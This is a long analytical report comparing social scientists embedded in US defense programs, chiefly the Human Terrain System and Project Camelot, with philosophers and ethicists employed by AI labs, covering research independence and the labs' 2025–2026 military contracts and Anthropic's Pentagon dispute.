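# What Social Scientists Embedded in Defense Programs Can Teach Ethicists Inside AI Labs

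## Social scientists in defense programs and ethicists in AI labs

An embedded researcher works inside the organization whose decisions the research should inform, and depends on that organization for access and usually for pay. The US military and intelligence services have employed such researchers for about a century. Many were anthropologists, who study how groups of people live, usually by spending long periods among them, and others were psychologists, sociologists or political scientists. Some explained foreign villages to infantry officers, and some advised interrogators. Members of their professions have argued for just as long over whether anyone can do this work ethically.

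A much newer group works for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These labs employ philosophers, ethicists and specialists in sociotechnical research, the study of how a technology and the people and institutions around it affect each other. Here, "lab ethicist" means anyone an AI lab employs to study or advise on the moral and social side of its systems, though few people hold that title. This report compares the two groups because lab ethicists, like anthropologists on an army base, are paid by the organization they study. It covers the military group first because that group has a longer history.

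### A century of defense work

Several of the military cases involve counterinsurgency, the effort of a government and its allies to defeat an armed rebellion whose fighters live among civilians. These rebels depend on those civilians for food, recruits and silence. Counterinsurgency doctrine therefore calls for winning over or controlling the population as well as killing fighters. An army that follows this doctrine needs to know who leads a village, which families are feuding and what people are angry about, and social scientists are trained to find these things out.

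The American Anthropological Association (AAA), the main professional body of US anthropologists, took a side in several of the disputes that followed. In order, the main cases apart from the largest recent one are these:

- 1919: Franz Boas, the founder of academic anthropology in the United States, charged in a letter to *The Nation* that four anthropologists had used research as a cover for spying during the First World War, and the AAA censured him for it.
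- 1940s: The War Relocation Authority, which ran the internment camps for Japanese Americans, employed anthropologists and other social scientists as "community analysts" who reported on the inmates and advised the camp administrators.
- 1964–1965: The Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded institute at American University, planned Project Camelot, a large study of what causes revolutions and how governments can head them off, until an outcry in Chile led the defense secretary to cancel it.
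- From 1964: RAND, a research corporation that lived largely on military contracts, interviewed prisoners, defectors and refugees in South Vietnam to learn why Viet Cong guerrillas kept fighting.
- 1970: Student opponents of the Vietnam War published papers from an anthropologist's files as evidence that scholars were helping with counterinsurgency in Thailand, and the quarrel split the AAA.
- From 2002: Military psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, while two psychologists on contract to the CIA designed its brutal interrogations of terrorism suspects and took part in them.
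- 2008: Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched the Minerva Research Initiative, which gave university researchers grants for unclassified social science on subjects of military interest.

The Human Terrain System (HTS) was a US Army program that put social scientists into combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007 to 2014. In *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, Price (2017) likens the reception of HTS to that of Project Camelot: academics accused both programs of spying, the press coverage was bad, and the military pulled back.

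### The Human Terrain System

By 2005 the United States was fighting insurgencies in two countries whose languages and customs few of its officers knew. That year Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist, and Andrea Jackson proposed in *Military Review*, an Army journal, that the Defense Department create a single organization for cultural knowledge. Its social scientists would do research in the field and advise commanders.

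Roadside bombs made the idea urgent. In *The Human Terrain System*, a book-length study that the Army War College published in 2015, Sims argues that historians who attribute the program only to the new enthusiasm for counterinsurgency give only half the explanation. Commanders knew little about the networks of people behind the bombs, and the crisis made the Pentagon willing to try unusual things. HTS took shape around the Defense Department organization responsible for defeating those bombs. In 2006 the Army backed a trial of five teams for about $20 million. McFate, who also contributed to the Army's new counterinsurgency manual, and Steve Fondacaro, a former Army officer, led the program for its first few years under the Army's Training and Doctrine Command.

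The first team, five people called AF1, joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division on February 7, 2007. It was based at Forward Operating Base Salerno in Khost province, eastern Afghanistan. By Price's account, later teams had five to nine members. One or two were academic social scientists. The team leader was generally a serving or retired officer, several research analysts gathered information in the field, and one or two research managers handled the data and its classification. Other teams worked at the levels above the brigade. HTS's social scientists came from many disciplines, though newspapers often described it as an anthropology program. Those Sims interviewed held degrees in political science, geography, theology, archaeology, international relations, war studies and anthropology.

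A brigade commander, who led about 3,000 soldiers, already had some help dealing with civilians. Civil affairs units assessed, repaired and built things such as roads and irrigation, and psychological operations units delivered messages to the population. Neither did sustained research on what local people thought or how they lived, so the Human Terrain Team was supposed to do it. Its members talked to civilians, often through an interpreter and with soldiers around them, and reported to the brigade staff so that the commander could use what they learned in planning. When a brigade went home, the team was supposed to stay in its district and pass on what it knew to the next one.

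In one of Sims's examples, Ryan Evans, a team social scientist, was on patrol with British infantry in Babaji, in Helmand province, in the spring of 2011. The patrol crossed a wheat field to avoid footpaths that insurgents might have mined. An Afghan man sitting nearby shouted at them in Pashto that the British had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of poppy, and now the same British soldiers were walking through it. His anger had to do with a development program that gave seed and fertilizer to farmers who abandoned opium. Babaji had received nothing from it in the previous year because insurgents had held the area until a few months before. A rifle company could easily have recorded only that a man had shouted, but a brigade staff trying to work out why a district was hostile could use the incident to connect a grievance to a policy that somebody could change.

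Contrary to the design, many teams split up, and their members worked individually with battalions, companies or even platoons. Evans writes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, that nobody had the time or opportunity for proper ethnography, the long immersion that anthropologists regard as their core method.

Evans also disputes HTS leaders' claim, made to the press, the anthropologists and their own trainees, that HTS was not an intelligence program. He says that it reported to the intelligence staff of the Training and Doctrine Command, that an Army budget document listed it as a military intelligence program, and that he was himself on the Defense Department's intelligence personnel system. His team sat within its brigade's intelligence section, but he denies that its members had anything to do with lethal targeting.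 Price's description of the paperwork supports Evans's view of the program. The founders had hoped to publish widely and keep their ties to universities, but almost all the teams' reports were marked "For Official Use Only", and many were secret. Evans has the stronger case that HTS was organizationally an intelligence program, whatever one thinks of how brigades used the reports.

The program grew faster than it could handle. Commanders liked what they heard about the first teams, and General David Petraeus supported them. Green (2015) reports in *Turnaround* that the Army's requirement rose from five teams to 26 within a year and that the annual cost passed $100 million. The number of teams eventually reached 31.

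The Army relied on contractors to fill the positions, and the first main one was the defense company BAE Systems. Green, a personnel manager in HTS, describes hiring standards that ran "from minimal to nonexistent". Many recruits were hired without an interview. Evans had two ten-minute phone interviews, and as far as he knows nobody called his references. He met one recruit who hoped to bring Christianity to Afghanistan and another who had already been expelled from the country once and wanted to return to fund a doll factory. Training lasted five and a half months, of which he estimates perhaps two weeks were useful. He blames the Army, which wrote the contract, more than the companies that carried it out.

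In late 2008, the United States and Iraq signed an agreement that put American contractors in Iraq under Iraqi law. HTS managers feared arrests, so they decided to convert all 150 team members from contractors to government employees, and gave them until May 31, 2009, to accept or go home. The office in charge was overwhelmed with questions and forms. It met the deadline, but more than a third of the deployed workforce quit.

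By then three of the program's social scientists had died from attacks in 2008. A roadside bomb killed Michael Bhatia, a political scientist, in Khost in May. In June a bomb in a council building in Baghdad's Sadr City district killed Nicole Suveges, also a political scientist. In November Paula Loyd was talking to a man in a village in Kandahar province about fuel prices when he doused her with fuel and set her alight. She died of the burns the following January. Until at least late 2010, Evans reports, trainees got no practical instruction in handling firearms or surviving combat before they deployed. He paid for a private shooting course in Oklahoma during his leave.

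HTS team members regularly claimed to work more than twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and Green concedes that some padded their timecards while doing little. When one team leader limited the hours people could claim, a program official "fired" him from the war zone without legal authority. In 2016, Army Times carried the findings of a *USA Today* investigation, including that some members had earned $280,000 a year for work that investigators suspected nobody had done. The article also describes documented racism and sexual harassment, and a 2010 Army finding that the program was "fraught with waste, fraud and abuse". Evans confirms that harassment was a serious problem both in training and overseas, and says a lack of accountability in HTS made it worse, though he adds that the wider military had the same problem. Green likewise notes that padded timecards were common among federal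 workers deployed to both wars. That mitigates the padding somewhat, but his account of the management suggests that HTS was unusually ill-equipped to catch it. Its finance section consisted of one timekeeper, a soldier with no background in civilian pay.

Congress withheld tens of millions of dollars between late 2009 and early 2010 and ordered an outside assessment. In June 2010 the Army abolished the program manager post and appointed a serving colonel, Sharon Hamilton, as director. She approved written policies on hiring, pay and travel, many of which had been left unsigned. Over the next two years the program dismissed more than a dozen people and required most employees to leave after each deployment and reapply if they wanted another. Green calls the result a turnaround. He was partly assessing his own office, but Army Audit Agency auditors found in 2014 that the program complied with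 the rules. He also grants that HTS became much more closed to the press after 2010, so its critics had little way of knowing about any improvement.

Budget documents put spending at more than $725 million from 2007 on, according to Army Times, while Price and Green both estimate the total at close to $800 million. Annual spending rose from $20.4 million in 2006 to a peak of $159 million in 2010, and the budget was still $135 million in 2012.

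The teams left with the brigades. The last one in Iraq departed in 2011 according to Sims, or 2012 according to Price, and the last ones in Afghanistan left in 2014. By then HTS had a wide range of opponents, including the AAA, which had condemned it at the outset, journalists, members of Congress, and some officers who thought it kept the Army from learning about culture for itself. Its supporters were chiefly brigade commanders, some of whom credited their teams with reducing violence. On September 30, 2014, the Army folded what remained into a small office, the Global Cultural Knowledge Network.

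Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the program had ended. The Army announced in 2015 that it had terminated HTS the year before because teams were no longer required in the field. A defense official then told *USA Today* that HTS still existed as a "program of record" eligible for future money, and that the new network was part of it rather than a replacement. The network had two officers, two civilian employees, five contractors and about $1.2 million a year. An internal memo gave staff at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, advice on presenting the network to skeptics, and listed "Smells like HTS?" under the heading "Evil People Questions." Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican and the program's most persistent opponent in Congress, accused the Army of treating people like fools.

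The two versions are broadly consistent. The Army had stopped sending social scientists to war but kept a desk at Fort Leavenworth from which it could start again. Price, writing a year later, calls the network a remnant. The contractor CGI Federal ran it, and it maintained the library of old team reports. Plans for a new team in the Pacific never received funding.

### Lab ethicists in late 2026

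Frontier AI development means building models at or near the limit of what AI can do. A lab first trains a very large neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data, at great expense. It then trains the network further to answer questions, carry out tasks and behave as the company intends. This later training requires decisions that an engineering degree does little to prepare people for, such as when the model should refuse a request, how blunt it should be with a person in distress, and whose wishes should take priority when a customer and the company want different things.

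Philosophers now do much of this work, and newspapers began to cover it in 2026. Labs sometimes offer jobs to philosophy students before they graduate, according to a report by Benjamin Sutherland in *The Economist*, summarized in the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026). In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended the subject to young people and said of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them", as quoted in the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

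It is hard to say how many philosophers work at AI companies. Sutherland said in a radio interview, WEKU's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), that he had not been able to get good numbers, though he believed the philosophers held fairly senior positions. The closest thing to a roster is *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), which Daily Nous, a website for academic philosophers, published in March and updated in July. It names four philosophers at Anthropic, with a fifth due to join, and five at Google DeepMind, "and probably others". Readers added more in the comments, at Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere in Google. Those additions come from colleagues and former supervisors, whose word is decent evidence of where someone works but weaker evidence of what they do there.

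No philosopher then working at OpenAI appears in the list or the comments. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" in designing ChatGPT's rules. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports the remark as if OpenAI had employed them. Someone a company consults once is not an embedded researcher, so the figure is little evidence of how many philosophers worked at OpenAI.

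The best-known lab ethicists write the documents that set out how a model should behave. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, was a research scientist at OpenAI before joining the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. She now leads the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and is the primary author of its "constitution". In an interview for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), she described the job as mostly "teaching the models what it is to be good".

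Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and conduct that the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority, so all its other guidance should agree with it. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to read, so it includes a warning that people may find parts of it odd. It covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to the text, as did several Claude models.

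Another contributor, Joe Carlsmith, had led research on the possible impact of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said that he would help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", and the slashes suggest that the work did not yet have a settled name. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) records a lecture he gave at Yale Law School the following spring. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher on leave from the University of Texas, announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character", where alignment means the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it. Sutherland reports that philosophers at Google write the company's AI Principles.

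Other staff study the people who use the models. Most have a background in social or computer science, and they belong among the sociotechnical researchers. Anthropic's societal impacts team built Clio, a system that sorts large numbers of conversations with Claude by topic, so that researchers can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial that tracked loneliness and chatbot dependence among about a thousand people who used ChatGPT over four weeks.

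A third kind of work is holding discussions with outsiders. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a series of dialogues the company has held with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company began with what it calls "wisdom traditions" and says it will later talk with a broader range of people.

Policy jobs are more conventional. Lisa Miracchi Titus gave up a tenured post in philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and is an AI policy manager at Meta. Ken Archer, who was writing a dissertation on phenomenology and AI, leads responsible AI at Microsoft, according to his supervisor. Google DeepMind has also opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes longer essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In one of the first essays,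 Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies that governments could use against economic disruption.

Research on whether a machine could be conscious attracts the most headlines. Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin to study this question, and IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* presented the appointment as a major shift for the industry. Shevlin describes his role more calmly on his own website, where he gives his title as "Philosopher at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge" and lists machine minds and human-AI relationships among his subjects. Geoff Keeling, another philosopher at Google, works on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect.

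Some of the people advising AI firms do not hold senior roles. Samuel Elgin, one of the philosophers who replied to Daily Nous, does what he calls light consultancy for AI firms. He gives a model a moral dilemma, asks what one ought to do and why, challenges the weak points in its answer, and writes a report for the firm on where the reasoning went well and badly. He does none of the programming. Another reader replied that she did the same work and wondered whether it was for the same company.

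Terms of employment also vary. Askell and Carlsmith are on Anthropic's staff, while Shevlin has kept his Cambridge affiliation and Lederman says he will keep teaching at New York University. David Kinney spent fourteen months at Google as a visiting researcher on responsible AI while holding posts at Yale and then Washington University in St. Louis. He still does some consulting for a startup.

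## How far the two kinds of job are alike

Anyone who uses the military cases as a guide to AI labs is arguing from analogy. The argument has three steps:

1. Work inside defense programs carried certain risks because the jobs had certain features.
2. Lab ethicists' jobs have the same features.
3. Lab ethicists' jobs therefore carry the same risks.

A similarity between the two jobs supports the argument only if it helped cause the risk in defense programs. People in both jobs tend to hold advanced degrees, for example, but the degrees did not cause the risk. Likewise, a difference weakens the argument only if it removes a cause of the risk. Lab ethicists do not cross minefields, which makes them less likely to die at work but doesn't affect whether their employers will let them publish. Even a good analogy is only a reason to check whether a lab has a problem.

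Five risks recur in the defense cases: researchers cannot pursue or publish answers their employer dislikes, the people they study have not really agreed to be studied, nobody acts on the researchers' advice, the researchers end up serving aims they came to change, and outsiders stop believing them. A more serious risk is that the work helps someone hurt the people it describes.

The AAA tried to sort out these risks during the Iraq war. In November 2005 it authorized the Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology with the US Security and Intelligence Communities (CEAUSSIC), partly to settle whether the association's newsletter should print job advertisements from those agencies. The eight members included David Price, who later wrote about HTS, and anthropologists who worked at Sandia National Laboratories and the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity. In the AAA's *Final Report* (2007),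 they declined to rule out such work or to recommend it, and told anthropologists to examine the particular job closely.

One of their examples is an anthropologist who helps a special operations unit get medical supplies to a remote town in northern Afghanistan and agrees not to publish an account of it. The secrecy is bad for scholarship, but the townspeople know about the project and benefit from it. Advising on how to infiltrate local institutions in a combat zone is ethically different, even if the employer, pay and secrecy are the same, so the cause of each risk has to be identified separately.

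### Features the jobs share

Six features of defense work could plausibly have produced these risks. The most obvious is that the employer pays the social scientist. The commission noted that a consultant who lives entirely on fees must rely on the same organizations for the next contract, while one with an academic salary does not have to. AI labs have people in both positions, since some of their philosophers keep university posts.

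The employer also controls access. HTS members usually met villagers in the company of soldiers, on patrols that others had planned. A lab ethicist sees unreleased models and user data only with the company's permission. A researcher who depends on the goodwill of a colonel or an executive has a reason to soften bad news, even if nobody asks for that. The commission warned that anthropologists in secret agencies may start to fit their writing and recommendations to the institution's culture, and it saw the same risk in closed bureaucracies generally.

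Either employer can stop a researcher from publishing. The Army restricted almost all HTS reports, and a lab can treat an unwelcome finding as confidential business information. The American Anthropological Association's commission compared classified work with proprietary industrial work and observed that many anthropologists in both manage to publish anyway. It also distinguished hiding informants' names, which ethnographers have long done to protect the people they study, from hiding findings to protect an employer, though people call both secrecy. The same distinction applies to AI labs. Clio protects users by keeping individual chats from Anthropic's own researchers, whereas a lab that hid an embarrassing result would be protecting itself.

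Defense agencies paid for social science because they meant to use it in operations, and brigade staffs used information from their social science teams in planning. AI labs likewise build their ethicists' work into a product.

In both settings, the work also affects people who aren't party to the contract. The Afghans and Iraqis affected by a brigade's decisions had signed no agreement. A model's users have at least accepted terms of service, but the people they ask about, or write to with the model's help, have not.

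The last feature is public standing, since an organization may look better for having experts on culture or morality. The labs go further here than the military did. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both publicly cited the philosophers their companies hired or consulted. Newspapers often called HTS an anthropology program, which lent it some of the discipline's standing. However, military staff told the commission that a small but significant share of their academic consultants asked not to be named, so the military could get no public credit for consulting them.

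Most of these features also appear in work outside the military. Rubinstein (2011), in *Ethics, Engagement, and Experience*, compares anthropologists who work with the military to those who work in medicine. He points out that medical anthropologists also deal with life and death, and that the critics among them accuse colleagues who help hospitals of supporting a system that harms patients. In his view, every response to a harmful system does some harm of its own, so each person has to weigh the particular case, including how much they themselves depend on the state.

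His comparison helps test the argument. If an anthropologist in a hospital also depends on the institution for pay and access, that dependence cannot be what made defense work especially troubling. It explains the ordinary pressure on any in-house expert, including lab ethicists. Defense work also involved armed force and state secrecy, and a lab does not take on the risks they caused merely because it pays its ethicists.

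### Which defense job a lab job resembles

CEAUSSIC sorted the work that military and intelligence agencies wanted from anthropologists into at least four tasks: policy, organizational study, cultural training and operations. A chart in its report adds analysis, such as in-depth studies of foreign cultures, and divides operations into direct and indirect. In direct operations, an anthropologist works alongside a unit and advises its commander, as in HTS. In indirect operations, planners build anthropological knowledge into what the unit does.

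| Task | Defense example | The commission's advice | Nearest lab job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Helping to write military doctrine | No worked example | Managing AI policy, or writing company principles |
| Organizational study | Interviewing staff and recommending changes to the institution | Acceptable, with care over classification and the people studied | Studying how the lab makes decisions |
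| Cultural training | Teaching a platoon about Iraq before it deploys | Acceptable within the code of ethics | Briefing engineers on moral or religious traditions |
| Operations | Advising a commander in the field | Unlikely to satisfy the code; decline if it does not | Writing a model's character |

The row for organizational study is the hardest to fill for AI labs, because the best-known lab ethicists work on models, users or moral questions, and none is known for studying the lab itself. Yet organizational study was among the tasks that troubled the commission least. The commission also based some of its hopes for working inside on such study, because anthropologists knew so little about how powerful institutions run. Clio and the trial of loneliness among ChatGPT users fit better under analysis, since they produce findings that others may or may not act on.

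Askell's job is less like cultural training than her description of it as teaching suggests. Anthropic uses the constitution she helped write to train Claude, so her work helps to make the system that deals with the public. An instructor who lectures a platoon, by contrast, is speaking to soldiers who can argue with the lecture or forget it, and whose officers answer for what they do.

Writing a constitution for a model is closest to indirect operations and far from observation. It also resembles policy work, because a constitution is similar to an army field manual, such as the one McFate contributed to. But officers decide how far to follow a manual, whereas a lab adjusts a model until its behavior comes closer to the constitution. The adjustment is imperfect, so the author does not control what the model does in any one conversation.

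The commission worried in particular, however, that anthropologists working in operations would gather information from people who might then become targets. Kerry Fosher, the member from Marine Corps intelligence, drew up a table of eleven ways these jobs vary, including who pays, who does not know about the work, and what it is for. The combination that caused most concern was, roughly, fieldwork for a security agency among a group that interests it, done to make it easier to harm or destabilize somebody, with the sponsor and the results hidden from the people studied and from other scholars. Writing a model's character resembles HTS in how directly the work takes effect, but a published constitution with named authors has almost none of the properties that made HTS most alarming.

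### What the differences change

The gravest risk is much weaker for a company that sells a chatbot to the public, because it cannot kill the people its researchers describe, as an army can. It can still do harm on a large scale. HTS never had more than about 31 teams, each in one district or headquarters, whereas a mistake in a popular model's character can recur in every conversation where it is relevant. Such a mistake is likely to harm each person less but affect many more people. The absence of weapons does not make researchers more independent, since any employer can dislike a finding.

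A lab's users also don't live under occupation. A villager questioned in front of a patrol may not feel free to refuse, whereas most users can close the app. Coercion is therefore much less of a problem for users' consent, but they may still not know what the lab learns from their conversations or what it does with that knowledge.

Secrecy threatens independence less at a lab, because an ethicist who speaks out risks less. Disclosing classified information can be a crime, while a lab relies mainly on contracts and civil suits to keep its staff quiet. But a private employer may be worse for credibility, because a company's secrets lack the public controls that apply to a government's. Congress withheld HTS's money and ordered an outside assessment, and Army auditors checked the program's compliance. Journalists can also sue a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information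 Act, but they can't do the same for a lab's internal memos.

Employees who can leave easily face less pressure on their independence. Leaving a lab is easier than leaving the job was for a psychologist in uniform at Guantánamo. But HTS staff were mostly civilians, and more than a third of those deployed quit in 2009 when the Army changed their terms of employment. Labs can also restore the pressure by paying in company stock, which the Army could not do, because an ethicist whose savings depend on the company's success has a reason to stay and keep quiet.

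Labs also publish more than HTS did, including Anthropic's constitution and the trial on loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users. Outsiders can check published work, which reduces the risk to its credibility. Publication does less for the credibility of unpublished work, because readers of the published studies cannot tell which other questions the company looked into and dropped.

The biggest difference may be that many lab ethicists have no research subjects. They write, test and correct a product, so they do not face the problem of consent, although sociotechnical researchers who analyze conversations or run trials on users do. But research subjects also give a researcher someone other than the employer to answer to. The AAA's first ethics code, adopted in 1971, made the people studied an anthropologist's "paramount responsibility", and an anthropologist in an Army program could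 at least appeal to that. A philosopher who shapes a model has no research subjects on whose behalf to object, and if the company then asks that philosopher whether the model behaves well, the philosopher is evaluating their own work. Both facts make co-optation more likely and credibility harder to earn.

### AI labs as military suppliers

These contrasts are sharpest when a lab's customers are civilians, but some customers are military. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military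 advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The military used Claude to analyze intelligence data through a system called Maven, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon then clashed over how the military could use Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred Claude from "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive,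 Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Defense Department. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that, according to US official Jeremy Lewin, both companies accepted the compromise that Anthropic turned down. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), OpenAI promised to supply engineers who have security clearances to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Those researchers are the closest counterpart in any lab to a Human Terrain Team. They may never work on a battlefield, but they serve a military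 customer, and criminal law protects the secrets they learn.

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to use their technology on classified systems. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complains that the department released virtually no details of the terms.

Labs hire philosophers to think about questions such as when a model should refuse a request, and a military customer tried to settle that question by contract. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that one of the documents The Intercept obtained, an updated OpenAI contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer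 first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The final terms remain in doubt, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the clause.

The courts have split over Anthropic, partly because Hegseth used a different law for each of his two designations of the company. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not punish the company across the government and among its contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's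 warning that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said in September that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had already moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

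Anthropic refused the Pentagon despite serious harm to itself, which HTS could not have done because it was an Army program. But the accounts of that decision name Amodei and no philosopher, so it is evidence of a company's independence from a government and little evidence of an ethicist's independence from a company. The dispute may even have made it harder for ethicists to stay independent. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, which would give them more reason to watch what their employees say too.

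Military sales also create a problem for ethicists who never work on them. The American Anthropological Association's commission was especially wary of "compartmented" projects, in which a researcher handles one part without knowing what the others are doing or what the whole project is for. A philosopher who improves a model's reasoning for the general public may not know what a military customer will do with a version of that model. Anthropic's constitution does not cover all of the company's specialized models, so the people who wrote it may have shaped a model whose final rules somebody else wrote.

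### Where the comparison holds

The defense cases apply most directly to problems of independence, co-optation and credibility. Those problems came largely from pay, access, control over publication and the value of a respected scholar's name, all of which are also present in AI labs. Concerns about consent apply only to lab researchers who study users, and are mainly about what users know and how the company reuses what it learns. The complaint that nobody acts on the advice fits lab ethicists who write reports or recommend policy. It fits those who write descriptions of a model's character less well, because the company trains the model on what they write.

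Most lab ethicists' work differs from HTS in the ways that made HTS notorious. Some HTS researchers were killed in the field, they questioned villagers while working alongside an army, and the answers could have helped someone choose a target. The comparison is much closer for lab staff with security clearances who help a military customer use a model. Their work may contribute to decisions about force, and they could face prosecution for describing it.

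## Independence from the employer

Independence means the ability to choose a question, reach an answer and publish it even when the employer would prefer otherwise. Embedded researchers often have some of this ability and lack the rest. An Army contractor might study whatever she likes and publish none of it, while a company might publish every paper its ethicists write after steering them away from awkward subjects. Four parts of independence can fail separately:

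- Choice of question: who decides what the research is about.
- Freedom of findings: whether researchers can reach the conclusion that their evidence supports.
- Freedom to publish: whether people outside the organization get to read it.
- Security of job and income: whether researchers can afford to displease whoever pays them.

If every result pleases the employer, nobody can tell which of these a researcher had. It is more useful to ask what the employer did, or would have done, with an unwelcome result.

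### Choice of question

Project Camelot was supposed to be the largest social science project in the United States since the Second World War. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes a budget of $4 million to $6 million over three or four years. Researchers at the Army-funded Special Operations Research Office (SORO) would build a model of how societies become violent and refine it on 21 past conflicts. They would then apply it to five countries that seemed likely to have revolutions, and test it on one more. If it worked, the Army would have an early warning system for revolutions and tested procedures for preventing them.

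Many of the scholars thought they would change the Army's mind. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, said it rested on the conviction that nonviolent means could achieve what people sought through violence. Her colleague Robert Boguslaw called it an attempt to find nonmilitary solutions to international problems. The work was unclassified, and SORO advertised it. *Project Camelot and Chile* reprints a description that SORO sent in December 1964 to scholars it hoped to bring to a four-week conference in Virginia the next summer. But the task statement, an internal Army document, gave the purpose as helping the Army plan "advisory and assistance operations in developing nations".

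Both accounts of the project were accurate. The researchers could choose their theories and had a large say in which countries to study. Their plan covered how military action affects a conflict, so they could have found that the Army made things worse. But they could not turn the project into a study of whether the Army should prevent revolutions, because the Army was paying to learn how to prevent them.

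The trouble started in Chile, which was not among the five countries on SORO's list. Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was going there on other business in the spring of 1965 and agreed to explore whether Camelot could do research there. He told Chilean scholars and officials that the money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds academic research. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Chile, knew this was false. He had recently turned down an invitation to join Camelot and had a copy of the task statement, which identified the Army as the sponsor.

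Galtung showed it to Chilean colleagues. Newspapers on the left and the right denounced a "Pentagon plot", and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation. The US ambassador, who had heard nothing about Nutini's visit, sent Washington an angry cable. On July 8, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to open, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled the project, which had not yet officially begun.

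Irving Louis Horowitz, the sociologist who edited *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (1967), thought Project Camelot was unsound but objected to the way it ended. He argued that the government canceled it because it had become a nuisance to the State Department in Latin America, not because of any scientific fault, and he called that censorship. He also thought the researchers had misread their position. They believed the Army was submitting a problem to their scientific judgment, when it was hiring help.

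Other sociologists had a lower opinion of the science. Nisbet (1966), in *Project Camelot*, wrote that it "may well have been the worst single scientific project since King Canute". Even if he was right, McNamara cancelled the project for political reasons, and a sponsor could cancel good research for the same reasons. The affair also hurt people at SORO who had nothing to do with Chile. Rohde says they were gaining autonomy at the start of 1965, but by the end of the year they faced more security classification, more restrictions on their research designs, and new rules that let the State Department intervene in their work.

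Bernard didn't believe that universities offered an escape from this. *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, reports that she thought science without a patron was a utopian hope and recalled a surprising variety of opinion among Camelot's staff. The political scientist Gabriel Almond disagreed, arguing that science needs openness and that restrictive defense money destroys it. Bernard was right that every patron sets limits. But variety of opinion is poor evidence that researchers chose the question, since people can disagree about everything within a study and still be unable to change its purpose.

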